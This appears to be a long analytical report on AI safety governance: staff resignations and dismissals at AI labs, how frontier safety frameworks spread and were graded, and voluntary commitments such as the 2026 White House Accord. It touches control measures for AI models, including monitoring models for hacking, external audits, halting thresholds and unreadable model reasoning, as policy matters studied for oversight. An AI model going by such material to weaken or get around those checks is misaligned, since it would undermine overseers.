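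Two Anthropic employees soon backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) considers this support the main difference from earlier resignations over safety, when key staff who stayed had not given such endorsements.

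Hubinger and Marks explicitly responded to Coxon, which is unusually direct evidence that one person's statement prompted another's. The evidence is weaker for Julie Steele of OpenAI, who said that week that companies needed to slow down, and for Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who wrote on the Friday that he was worried AI "will kill us all". The Irish Times presents both as prompted by Coxon. That may well be right, but they had also lived through the same summer of security failures, which could have prompted them to speak.

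The article, first published by The New York Times, drew on accounts from a dozen employees across the companies. Six said that workers were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, used the occasion to announce the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. Resigning can draw attention to a concern, but it also ends an employee's chance to raise objections inside the company.

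Coxon seems mainly to have made people more willing to say in public what they had been saying in private. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for regulation, described a "dam break" after years in which researchers were afraid of seeming too extreme. There is little sign that Coxon changed what researchers believed. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent already put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10 percent when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI, close to Hubinger's estimate. Nine of the employees who spoke to the New York Times said staff had met in July, after the Hugging Face breach, to discuss what to do.

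Speaking up also became safer within days. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed. An Anthropic researcher who had called for caution on the Tuesday was agreeing with his chief executive by the Saturday.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September 2026. All three had worked on safety and publicly voiced alarm. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR's report had influenced Coxon, who called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July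 letter used.

The dismissals followed an investigation into a leak. On 1 September, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times reports that security staff later asked the three, among others, to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected that somebody had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help with its investigation, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

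Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They deny being the source of the leak and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing while he worked on it. Balesni says senior people knew about his discussions with other companies, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

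Korbak, Balesni and Wang each report a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak says the company told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message, she reported the mistake within minutes. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes Balesni as saying he believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

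OpenAI rejects this. In a 9 October statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman later said the use of Signal was unapproved but not the only reason, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

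OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three employees mishandled. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports only that the company alleges a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little, such as protecting the employees' privacy, limiting legal risk or keeping the information secret. It may also have learned from the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for, and thezvi thinks that telling him made the company look worse.

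Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in a less outspoken employee. To find out, an outsider would need to know how the company treated other staff who had used Signal with outside researchers or opened a message by mistake. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's investigators also questioned others, but doesn't say what those people had done or whether they kept their jobs.

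Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that this difficulty is itself a warning to the staff who remain.

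California's law would probably do little to protect the three over their contacts outside the company. At least some of them had the kind of safety job it covers, but it does not protect reports made to METR. Balesni might have a better case based on his discussions with a board member about his concerns over new model designs. He would have to show that he reasonably saw a specific danger of catastrophe and that the discussions contributed to his dismissal. The Hindustan Times account, from late October, mentions no lawsuit.

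### Has the dismissal silenced anyone?

Even if OpenAI had good grounds, a vague explanation can frighten employees who did nothing wrong. Suppose 50 researchers talk regularly to outside evaluators and the company dismisses one for sending out source code. If it gives that reason, the other 49 know what to avoid. If it says only that he mishandled sensitive information, the others have to wonder whether their own messages would count, and the safest response is to stop talking to evaluators.

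Much of what people have said about this chilling effect on dissent is prediction. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was clear: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Mishkin said the dismissals would chill dissent, and thezvi expected the same whatever the real reasons for them. They all had reasons to expect this effect, but none of them had measured it.

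There is little evidence of an actual effect. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times carried, that he and the others were hearing from former colleagues who were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is a party to the dispute. Thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals at all. They may have been afraid, but they may also have accepted the company's explanation or been told not to comment. Frightened employees are unlikely to give interviews about their fear, so outsiders can infer little from the lack of named witnesses. An anonymous survey, or a count of internal safety reports before and after September, would be more informative.

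The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but this has not happened so far. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November. Thezvi doubts that the access meets what Altman promised in September, and says that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

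Those agreements also affect what employees can achieve by talking to an assessor. Apollo Research, one of the four, says it can't publish information based on discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee who knows about a problem can therefore point an assessor towards it, but the assessor can't publish it on her word alone.

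## How safety frameworks are copied between companies

Frontier developers put many of their promises in safety frameworks, the policies that specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Outside assessors can check a company's conduct against these promises. Twelve companies published a framework between 2023 and 2025, and the documents have a lot in common. Some of the later companies probably copied the earlier ones, but companies can also end up with similar policies because the same government asked them all for one, or because the same experts advised them.

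### Three ways organisations grow alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell distinguished these explanations in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They wanted to know why organisations in the same field become similar even when this doesn't make them work better.

One reason organisations copy each other is pressure from those they depend on, such as a government or a major customer. If government pressure explains the spread of safety frameworks, companies would publish them around a deadline the government set, the companies closest to that government would be the most punctual, and the frameworks would contain what it asked for.

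When managers don't know what works, they also tend to model their organisation on one that seems successful. If safety frameworks spread this way, they would appear one after another, starting with a respected company's, and the later ones would repeat some of its arbitrary choices, such as the names of its risk levels.

Norms also spread through professional ties. People who trained together, sit on the same committees or move between employers come to share a view of what competent work looks like. Companies whose staff have such ties should therefore adopt frameworks earlier than other companies under the same government, and their frameworks should share concepts and methods more than exact wording.

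DiMaggio and Powell accepted that researchers often can't tell coercion, imitation and professional norms apart. A government may demand a policy that professionals designed, and a company that has to write one quickly may well start from a rival's.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and the evaluator METR published a general proposal for such policies later that month. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic developed its policy with METR. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

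No law required any of these three, but governments had taken an interest before the second one appeared. Seven companies shared safety policies ahead of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the news service MLex reported.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had signed. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish a framework for managing them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep a risk below its threshold. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025). Four more companies joined just before the summit. MLex named them on 7 February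 as the chipmaker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

Magic and the South Korean company Naver had published frameworks in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Canadian developer Cohere, G42 of Abu Dhabi and xAI published theirs in the days around the deadline, though xAI's was a draft. A March 2025 copy of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows 11 of the 20 signatories with a framework. Nvidia published one soon after, bringing the total to 12.

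METR still counted 12 in December 2025, the latest full count. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other eight signatories broke their promise, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). It does not include IBM, which summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework as of 3 June 2026, and urged Mistral to publish one.

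A company could publish a framework and still not fulfil its promise. A week after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original 16 signatories had missed at least one part of their commitments. Meta was one of them, although it had published a framework.

### What companies copied and what they changed

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies. All 12 describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model. Nine use capability thresholds, and the exceptions are Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's.

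The companies also list much the same dangers. In METR's table, 11 of the 12 policies cover biological or chemical weapons and 10 cover hacking. Six cover AI that automates AI research, but only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's cover manipulation. The Seoul commitments can't explain this pattern, because they left each company to define its own thresholds.

Some of the thresholds are similar in detail. Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Microsoft and G42 each have one for a model that could help someone with little specialist training make a biological weapon. All five also cover models that could help design a new kind of weapon. The companies could have copied these details from one another or consulted the same biosecurity specialists.

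A few shared phrases look more like copying. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Anthropic and G42 both say they will seek outside advice on "capability and safeguards assessments", an expression unusual enough to suggest a common source. Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, much as OpenAI originally did, but security engineers had long used the same four labels for software flaws.

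Companies differed more over whether to commit to halting development. METR found conditions for halting in eight of the twelve published policies. Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI left them out, although all four had agreed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control.

Companies that committed to halting development often left themselves a loophole. Meta would stop only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could continue if a competitor had a similar model. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than half marks for its halting policy. They gave xAI half marks for saying it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, which METR didn't count as a condition for halting development. METR recorded whether a policy contained each element, while Stelling and colleagues judged how firm and complete the commitment was.

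Outside review varies just as much. METR found accountability measures in all 12 policies, but it included companies' own internal oversight in that category. G42 promises an external audit every year. Anthropic's May 2025 policy provided for a review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. OpenAI requires outside checks of its security but not of whether it follows the framework as a whole. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mention outside experts without committing to an audit. No company promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

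### Who carried the idea between companies

METR has the best-documented role in spreading safety frameworks between companies. It introduced the general concept in 2023, helped with the first policy and then compared other developers' policies. On its page *Published company policies*, METR also offers developers its help and two sample frameworks to work from, one of them for companies that have not yet reached the frontier.

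SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues work, helped G42 write its framework. This is direct evidence of professional influence, since SaferAI has its own views about good risk management.

It is harder to connect particular texts to people who changed employers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky set out the logic of "if-then" commitments in 2024 and had argued that voluntary frameworks could serve as prototypes for regulation. He joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves show how small the field is, but nobody has traced a clause from one company to another through a person who moved.

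The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives its members a regular place to compare methods. Zhang and colleagues list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as members that have agreed to share safety information. All six have published a safety framework, compared with six of the other 14 Seoul signatories. The Forum has issued its own list of what a framework should contain, and Google DeepMind's framework cites "information shared through industry forums" as one basis for its thresholds. But these companies are among the largest and most closely watched AI developers, and might all have published frameworks without the Forum.

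In January 2025, Pistillo complained that the existing frameworks differed too much for outsiders to compare them. He suggested that the Forum lead its members towards a common set of early warning signs, which standards bodies could then formalise. His complaint is some evidence that companies were not simply copying Anthropic's text.

### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 percent for a moderately developed commitment, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may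 consider". One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

The scores are low. They range from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18.

| Company | First framework | Condition for halting development, according to METR | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | 34% |
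| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | 20% |
| Magic | 2024 | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | 2024 | No | 10% |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | 21% |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | 24% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | 8% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | No | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Yes | 16% |

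These grades are for documents, which may differ from what companies do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's properties, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. A company with careful staff and a vague framework would score badly. The choice of what to grade also affects the ranking. Meta scores one point above Google DeepMind here, but well below it on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers company practice more broadly.

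Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the leading companies, but found that other companies had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They suggest that the leaders may be able to learn from practices other companies have already worked out. Alternatively, companies with less advanced models may be under less pressure to carry out their commitments, which would make it easier for them to publish ambitious ones.

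The first reading seems right for Amazon, which had the top score for security measures. It runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, and its framework names the encryption standards it uses. The second reading is more plausible for commitments that apply only once a model becomes dangerous, because they require little of a company that doesn't expect to build such a model soon. G42's annual audit is a better test of sincerity because it is required regardless of what the company's models can do. If G42 published the auditor's findings each year, outsiders could see whether it was keeping the promise.

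G42's case also suggests a third explanation, which is that even a scrupulous grader will tend to give high marks to a framework that reflects its own idea of good practice. SaferAI graded G42's framework, which came third overall, after helping to write it. SaferAI discloses this, and readers can check its published scores and reasons for favouritism.

### Which route explains the spread?

Pressure from the Paris deadline best explains when companies announced their frameworks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks that year, and most of those appeared within days of the deadline. The pressure was mild, since neither host government had set a penalty for missing the date.

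There is some sign that companies closer to the host governments published more promptly. Google DeepMind, based in London, published just before the Seoul summit, and Naver, a South Korean company, published months before the deadline. But Samsung, also South Korean, produced only its framework for devices. In Abu Dhabi, G42 published and the Technology Innovation Institute did not, although both have close ties to the same government. SaferAI helped G42, which may be why it published, though a company that seeks such help has probably already decided to write a framework.

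Government pressure explains the contents of the policies less well. If companies had supplied what governments asked for, all 12 policies would contain thresholds and a duty to halt. The policies agree closely on which dangers matter, although governments had left that open, but differ on halting, although the Seoul text was explicit about it. METR, the Forum and a small community of researchers probably did more than governments to produce the agreement on dangers. Differences on halting would be expected if companies adopt the easier parts of a commitment first.

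China is a useful comparison because its developers answer to a different government. Chinese rules already required a security assessment before a public release, mainly to control content and protect users' rights. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge to test their models before release and throughout their use. Five others signed an updated version in July 2025. That month the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, much like the thresholds in American policies. Researchers had brought the idea to China, but by the end of 2025 none of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had published a policy based on it. Professional contact may spread the concept without leading companies to commit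 to it.

Imitation is the hardest influence to isolate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their policies one after another, which is consistent with imitation, but they could also have been responding to METR's proposal or to governments. The phrases the policies share suggest copying, but there are few of them. A researcher could set aside everything the Seoul text required, compare the remaining wording of each policy with what the company's rivals had already published, and check whether wording spread mainly from leaders to followers. Drafts and acknowledgements would help show whether a company copied a rival or both took a suggestion from the same adviser.

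Since 2025, developers have also faced legal pressure to adopt safety frameworks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California has required large developers to publish and follow one since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, copies nearly all of California's text. These laws drew on companies' voluntary policies and now influence how companies revise them. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute links fuller frameworks from five developers to the approaching legal deadlines.

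### Did copying raise the standard?

Copying safety frameworks raised the minimum standard for AI developers. No developer had such a policy before September 2023, and by 2026 two jurisdictions required one. Each new framework also made it harder for other companies to claim that such commitments were impractical.

Companies have not widely copied each other's best commitments. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' highest-scoring provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best practice would score 75 percent and the median company scores 20 percent. Companies could appoint risk officers and set up audit departments and board committees like those in banking or aviation without any new science, but most have not. On measuring risk and setting limits on it, the combined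 best practice would score only 39 percent, so companies have less to copy.

Later companies did not build on earlier companies' frameworks either. The seven that first published frameworks in 2025 score between 8 and 24 percent, all below Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison is slightly unfair because Anthropic and OpenAI had revised their policies by the time Stelling and colleagues graded them, but the newcomers could have read any revisions that came out before their own frameworks.

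Some of the provisions that spread weakened the commitments. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to consider a competitor's weaker safeguards when judging their own, and Google DeepMind added a similar provision in the third version of its policy. Companies have a fair reason to want this flexibility, since fixed limits could put them at a disadvantage while their rivals carry on. But when several companies judge their safeguards against each other's, one company's lower standard gives the rest grounds to lower theirs. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

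## How governments bring companies to sign together

Sixteen AI companies made the same promise together in Seoul because two governments had asked them to. When a government invites competitors to sign one text together, it changes what each company risks by signing and loses by staying away. The government also has to find wording that all of them will accept, which tends to weaken the promise.

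### What an invitation changes

A company that takes a costly precaution alone has to hope its rivals will follow. A government can remove that worry by collecting each company's agreement in private and announcing all the names at once. The organiser of an employee letter can do the same for nervous staff, but few private organisers could bring together the heads of competing companies.

Signing also brings prestige. When six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, their leaders had lunch with President Donald Trump. A seating chart described in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) placed Nvidia's Jensen Huang on his right and Elon Musk on his left. Trump said afterwards that the executives had also agreed on ways to ease local opposition to data centres, so the visit was useful to them beyond the prestige.

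There are so few frontier developers that journalists soon notice when one is missing from a joint commitment. They often can't tell, though, whether it refused or was never invited.

A government can also hint that a law is coming. In September 2023 the White House announced new signers to its voluntary commitments while, in its own words, it "moves urgently on regulatory action" (announcement copied on Longterm Wiki). Companies might sign to make a law look unnecessary, or because they expect the law anyway and want a say in its terms, and it is hard to tell which from the signature alone.

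The government's invitation doesn't necessarily protect companies from competition law. The signers of the 2026 accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

### Why a text that everyone signs asks for little

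Suppose six companies run 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 40 safety tests on each new model, and a government wants them all to promise some minimum. Each company would run up to five more tests for the prestige of signing. The least careful company will therefore accept a minimum of at most 15, so that is the highest minimum all six will sign. Four of them already meet it, and the other two add eight tests between them.

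If the companies expect a strict law should the talks fail, and each would run 15 more tests to avoid it, the government can ask for a minimum of 25. Four companies then have to do more, adding 43 tests between them. The government can therefore ask for more in a pledge when companies fear the alternative. It could also raise the minimum by letting the least careful company refuse, but that may be the company whose behaviour it most wants to change.

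Governments can also persuade a reluctant company to sign by keeping the wording vague. A developer that runs ten tests and one that runs forty can both promise "robust" testing.

A pledge that describes what most signers already do can still help, because a company that has publicly promised to continue a practice will find it more embarrassing to drop it when money is short. The pledge also gives newcomers and critics a standard they can point to.

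### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models for dangers before release, and to share what they learned about risks. They would protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to provide ways to identify AI-made images and audio, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

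Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, never appeared among the signers, though the White House may not have asked it to sign.

For the second group of companies, which signed in September, the White House extended the commitments to any model more powerful than the signer's own best one. The July version had covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that always stayed behind the industry's leaders could have signed it without ever having to do anything.

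The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Companies faced no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it describes one way for providers of general-purpose models to fulfil their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models.

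The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that refuses to sign the EU code of practice must still obey the AI Act and demonstrate compliance by other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signers can expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation goes too far, since the Act applies whether or not a company signs, but a company that refuses does have more to prove.

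The Commission presented signing as helpful to companies. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called the code "aligned with their needs", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

The Commission set no deadline for signing the code, but asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for them began. OpenAI said on 11 July that it would sign. Meta refused a week later. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. Google said on 30 July that it would sign.

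xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. The company said it supported AI safety but objected to other parts of the Act and the code as harmful to innovation (The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). Under a code with separate chapters, a company can accept the part it likes, whereas a single joint statement would have lost xAI altogether.

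About 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta had announced its refusal early enough for others to copy it, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta evidently thought it could safely stand out by refusing. It faced little risk at first, because the Commission's powers to demand information or recall models were due to start only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

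By 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Companies also merge or stop offering models, so the shorter list doesn't prove that any of them turned against the code. The big Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

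The EU didn't need every company to accept its text, because its law would still apply to those that refused. That left it freer to ask for things that Meta disliked.

### The White House Accord of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the document's own title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document is one page plus signatures. The signers agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

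| Layer | What each company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and stop them hacking other systems | How strict the controls must be |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | How much power the team has |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Who the auditor is and how it tests |
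| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the work and receive the teams' and auditors' reports | Whether anyone outside sees the reports |

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign this time. It isn't clear whether either declined.

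The Accord created no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signers accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, and said they would take the steps regardless. On the same day, Trump promised never to stifle the technology. As applied to the six-company example, he offered prestige but very little threat, which should support only a mild pledge. Lawmakers posed a greater threat. Crowell & Moring mention an Illinois law that requires safety audits, new California laws on validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that covers much of the same ground as the Accord. Companies may have signed partly to show that such laws weren't needed.

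Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audits and reviews (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

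The best argument for the Accord is that it provides for an external auditor and a board committee, when most companies' safety frameworks had provided for neither. Meta and xAI also signed, although Meta had refused the EU code and xAI had accepted only part of it. They may have signed more readily because the Accord was short and had no regulator behind it, or because their own country's president was the host.

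Critics said the Accord commits companies to very little. NPR found that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could define safety for themselves and would face no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that the Accord doesn't define terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls", or offer a way to measure them. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports both objections. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor or testing method.

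An auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" lets the company decide what is intended, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, pointed out that the Accord never mentions pacing, although Amodei and Altman had both called for it two weeks earlier. The Accord could affect the speed of development only indirectly, through the cost of the controls or through the effects that economists' models of races predict. Amodei said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

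Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a stricter test than good intentions. An arrangement makes someone accountable if others can observe their conduct and an independent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can withdraw a medical device from the market. Under the Accord, a committee of the company's own board hears the auditor's report. Independent directors might be tough, but they answer to shareholders, not to the public. Rost considers voluntary commitments by AI laboratories the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compares, though his ratings are one person's judgement.

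On 4 October Trump announced a task force, led by the Director of National Intelligence and three other officials, that would report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported on 15 October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. In December its members met the companies and set the deadlines for hiring auditors and convening board committees. According to CNA, the companies also agreed to announce by 31 December a process for keeping models out of systems they aren't meant to enter. Outsiders can check whether a company made that announcement on time, which they could not have done with the September text alone.

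### Did the signers of 2023 keep their promises?

The Accord is too recent to judge by its results, but the 2023 commitments have had time to take effect. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signers on what they had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

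The average score was 53 percent, and no company met all 30 indicators.

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

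(The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7 percent, but only 50 percent fits the averages it reports.)

Companies in the first group may have scored higher because they had two more months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the commitments suited the way those companies already worked. That fits the idea that a joint pledge tends to describe what the first signers already do. Apple came last, perhaps partly because it had only five months between signing and scoring. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places. As with safety frameworks, the Forum may have contributed little to this.

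Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9 percent in one place, but it can't exceed 20.8 percent if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.

The highest average, 92 percent, was for identifying AI-made images and audio. Half of the companies made no models that produced either, so they met the commitment without doing anything. The other half still averaged about 84 percent.

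Companies did best where meeting an indicator also helped them commercially. All 16 reported what their models could do, which any company would want its customers to know. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every kind of danger the White House listed, and only Google and Inflection met the indicator on giving trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

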